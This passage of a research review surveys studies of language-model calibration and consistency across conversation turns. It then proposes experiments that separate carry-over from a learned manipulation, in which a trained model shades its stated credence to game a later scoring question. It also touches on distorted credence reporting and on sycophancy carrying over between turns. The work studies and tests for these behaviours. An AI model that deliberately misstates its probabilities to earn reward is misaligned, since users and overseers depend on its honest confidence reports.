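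The two problems can also occur together. If a model predicts its later answer and the prediction stays in the conversation, carry-over may pull that answer towards the prediction. The prediction then affects whether it comes true, even if nobody rewards the model for matching it.

### Bets that exist only in the prompt

A model that reads about a bet in its prompt could imitate people who hedge, as long as its bets are related to the probabilities it gives. *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models* (Pal, Kitanovski et al., 2025) tested this relationship in seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

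The researchers first asked models for probabilities on open Metaculus questions, using both the numbers the models stated and their internal probabilities of answering true or false. Then they gave each model the market's probability and told it to bet in line with its beliefs, maximising either its expected money or the expected logarithm of its money. Both aims have an exact solution. If a model's credence is 70% and a ticket that pays $1 costs 60 cents, it should stake everything to maximise expected money, and a quarter of its money to maximise the expected logarithm.

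At most 79% of any model's bets were on the side its own probability favoured, and the GPT models bet on the other side more than half the time. Under the logarithmic aim, most models' bets were further from the right amount than a bet of zero would have been. Most models could bet correctly on artificial cases such as a fair coin, so trouble with the arithmetic doesn't fully explain these errors. The bets weren't random either, because the side a model chose under one aim usually matched its choice under the other.

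The market's probability may have changed the models' credences, which would be sensible. But moving part of the way towards the market should only shrink a bet, not reverse it. If these models often bet against their own stated probabilities, they seem unlikely to hedge carefully between two answers. Newer models may be more consistent.

A model could also have learned a reporting strategy in training. If a developer had trained it to answer 68% when its credence was 80%, it might keep doing so in ordinary conversations where its answers aren't scored. A distorted answer to an unscored question therefore doesn't show that the wording of the prompt caused the distortion.

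### Inconsistency between separate conversations

Contradictory answers are weak evidence that one question has affected another, because models contradict themselves even when the questions never meet. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, asked models logically related questions in separate queries. If a model gives an event the probability a and its negation the probability b, they measure the inconsistency as

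−2 ln[√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)].

This is the profit that someone trading against the model could guarantee in a certain kind of market. It is zero when a and b add up to 100%. When they are 50% and 60%, it is about 0.01, and Paleka and colleagues use that value as the limit for passing. OpenAI's o1-mini failed this check on 58% of the pairs from forecasting sites and 52% of the pairs based on news articles. The model failed almost as often when the two questions were paraphrases of each other.

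A shared conversation could hide this inconsistency. A model that would answer 60% to each question separately might answer 60% to the first and then 40% to the second so that they add up to 100%. Its answers would look more coherent, but it would have learned nothing about the event. Paleka and colleagues similarly adjusted GPT-4o mini's answers to related questions to make them consistent with one another. This improved consistency on the checks they had adjusted for, but it didn't reliably improve consistency on other checks or accuracy.

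### What an earlier answer does to a later one

*Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026) reports the closest test of whether one answer affects the next. Armstrong put either "Yes" or "No" into a model's own turn as its answer to a question, such as whether chess is a sport, and measured how this changed its answer to another question about the same thing. He used 3,600 pairs of questions and 22 open models. The two versions of each conversation differed by a single token, so that token must have caused any difference in the second answer.

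On average, the inserted answer changed the probability of a "Yes" to the second question by 6 to 22 percentage points in 21 of the models, and by 71 points in the other, a very small model. The direction of the change varied widely. In Llama-3.1-8B, a "Yes" to the first question made a "Yes" to the second more likely for only 19% of the pairs. In one version of Qwen3-4B, that share was 12% with a prompt to answer as a survey respondent and 81% with a prompt to be a helpful assistant.

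Some of these shifts are reasonable: someone who calls chess a sport is less likely to call it mainly a hobby. But the reversal in Qwen3-4B shows that the relation between the questions isn't the only cause. Armstrong also found that removing a single pattern of internal activity from each model left at most 17% of the shift, whereas removing a random pattern made little difference. His questions were all yes-or-no, so the figures don't measure how far an answer of 80% would move a later percentage.

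A model's later answers also depend on how the conversation presents an earlier one. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) describes 167 conversations in which a model had already accepted a false claim. The model repeated the falsehood in 70 cases when the history kept the claim as an assertion, together with the model's own false answer, but in only 13 when the history presented the claim as an unverified quotation. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) reports experiments that held the question fixed and varied the turn before it. Refusals and flattering agreement with the user carried over more than factual errors did.

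### Overconfidence in the model's own answers

Models are usually asked for their confidence in an answer after giving it, so having given the answer could directly affect the confidence they report. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed six open models multiple-choice questions, each with an answer, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. The answer appeared either in the model's own turn or in the user's message. The table gives the average effect of putting it in the model's turn rather than the user's message, on questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test.

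| How they measured confidence | Rise in confidence | Rise in calibration error (ECE) |
|---|---|---|
| Internal probability of calling the answer true | 15.8 points | 0.098 |
| Stated percentage | 18.1 points | 0.179 |
| Words from "very low" to "very high" | 26.8 points | 0.261 |

GPT-5.2 showed the same tendency, with confidence rising by 8 to 22 points. The effect also appeared on maths problems and on questions without listed options. A habit of flattering the user would produce the opposite effect, since the models assigned lower confidence to the user's answers than to their own.

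On the multiple-choice questions, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked the models to rate all four options in turn, including many answers the models would never have chosen. The average confidence ratings for the four options added up to roughly 200% to 315%, depending on the method, when the answers were presented as the model's own, compared with 135% to 243% when they were presented as the user's. Wording may account for part of the gap, because one prompt asked about "your answer" and the other about "the answer". Even so, someone who wants a model's credence can easily reduce this overconfidence by copying the answer into a new user message before asking about it.

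### Updating and repeating a probability

In another experiment, Pal and colleagues gave models some of a patient's measurements and asked whether the patient had diabetes. In a second turn, they revealed the remaining measurements and asked again. Both times, they read the probabilities from the models' internal activity. They also asked how likely the new measurements would be with and without the disease, and used Bayes' theorem to calculate what the second answer should have been. For example, if the first probability is 30%, and the new measurements have a 60% chance with the disease and 20% without it, the second probability should be 0.18/(0.18 + 0.14), or 56%.

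The average squared difference between the calculated and actual answers was 0.06 for Llama 3.1 8B, or a gap of about 24 points, and between 0.11 and 0.25 for the other models. In every model except GPT-4o, the second answer predicted the diagnosis less well than the first, despite the extra evidence. Anchoring is one possible cause, but the models may instead have been poor at using the full set of measurements. Pal and colleagues didn't report testing this by giving the models all the measurements at once in a fresh conversation.

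The result of a consistency test can also depend on how the experimenter measures confidence. Pal and colleagues told models that their answers were wrong and checked whether the models defended confident answers more often than doubtful ones. On one set of factual questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.64 on a scale from −1 to 1 when the researchers measured confidence by repeated sampling, and −0.89 when they used the model's internal probability of the answer.

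Harshavardhan (2026), in *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models*, compared confidence reports repeated within one conversation with reports from fresh conversations. Over five turns of one conversation, Claude Sonnet 4.6 lowered its confidence by an average of 3.2 points, compared with 0.4 points in fresh conversations. The confidence of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed by less than a point in either case.

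These results are very shaky. They rest on 15 questions per model, a third of which had no single correct answer. The confidence prompt was supposed to appear only once per question, so it is unclear how Harshavardhan measured a change from the first turn to the fifth. When Gemini answered the same questions again in fresh conversations, its calibration error fell from 0.327 to 0.005. A model remembers nothing between such conversations, so repetition alone can't explain the improvement.

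None of these experiments, nor any other study found so far, isolates hedging or manipulation between calibration questions. Even ordinary confidence in longer conversations is underexplored, according to *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (2026).

### Comparisons for a decisive test

A decisive test needs questions whose honest answer the experimenters know, such as the chance of drawing red from an urn with 80% red balls. They could train several copies of one model to state this chance and then predict the Brier score of their answer. The copies would differ only in the relative stake, the weight on the second reward. Another copy would have a stake of 1 but receive credit for each answer separately. That copy and a copy trained with a stake of 0 should both say 80%.

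The table shows the results the experimenters should see if training finds the best answers and the training examples include advance notice of the second question whenever there is one.

| Comparison | Carry-over alone | Learned manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Second question in the same conversation or a fresh one | The second answer changes | The second answer can stay the same, because it only has to fit the first |
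| Second question announced in advance or not | The first answer stays at 80%, apart from any effect of the wording | The first answer is 68% if the question is announced and 80% if it isn't |
| Order of the questions reversed | The effect moves to whichever answer now comes later | The stated chance of red is 68% in either order |
| Relative stake of 0, 0.1 or 1 in training | No change | The first answer is 80%, 78% or 68% |

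For the fresh conversation, the experimenters would copy the first answer into the new prompt. They should attribute it once to the model and once to the user, because the attribution alone can shift confidence by many points. They should also control for whether the second question is announced. If it follows half the time without warning, a model with a stake of 1 should settle on a first answer of about 73%.

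Testing for hedging requires a different pair of questions, such as the ones about the rain and the river path. If the developer simply adds the two rewards, the model should give the path 50%. If the developer caps the total at 1.5, the model should give the path less than 50% when it has already said 70% for rain. If it also lowers its answer without the cap, something other than the reward is causing the change.

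To detect an order effect, experimenters must choose questions on which the model's answers can change. In *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, Kang (2026) designed a test that presents pairs of yes-or-no questions in both orders, keeps the first answer in the conversation and swaps the answer labels. In his pilot with one small model, the answers were almost certain for 17 of 18 pairs, which left little room for an order effect. Changing the labels also altered several results.

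Stated percentages can be too coarse as well. Shrivastava, Kumar and Liang (2025), in *Language Models Prefer What They Know*, cite an earlier finding that GPT-4 gave a confidence of 0.9 on half of all questions across 12 datasets. A shift from 80% to 78% wouldn't show up in percentages that coarse. Shrivastava and colleagues got better rankings by showing a model two of its answers together and asking which one it was more confident in. But this method puts both questions in the same prompt, so it can't be used to measure carry-over.

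*Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (2026) proposes measuring calibration error separately at each turn, which would show whether answers to a question are less well calibrated when it comes second. If the questions are about draws from urns, experimenters can compare the reports directly with the known chances. If individual reports have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, 11 independent reports in each group would usually be enough to detect a fall in the average from 80% to 68%, but detecting a fall to 78.2% would take about 480 in each group.
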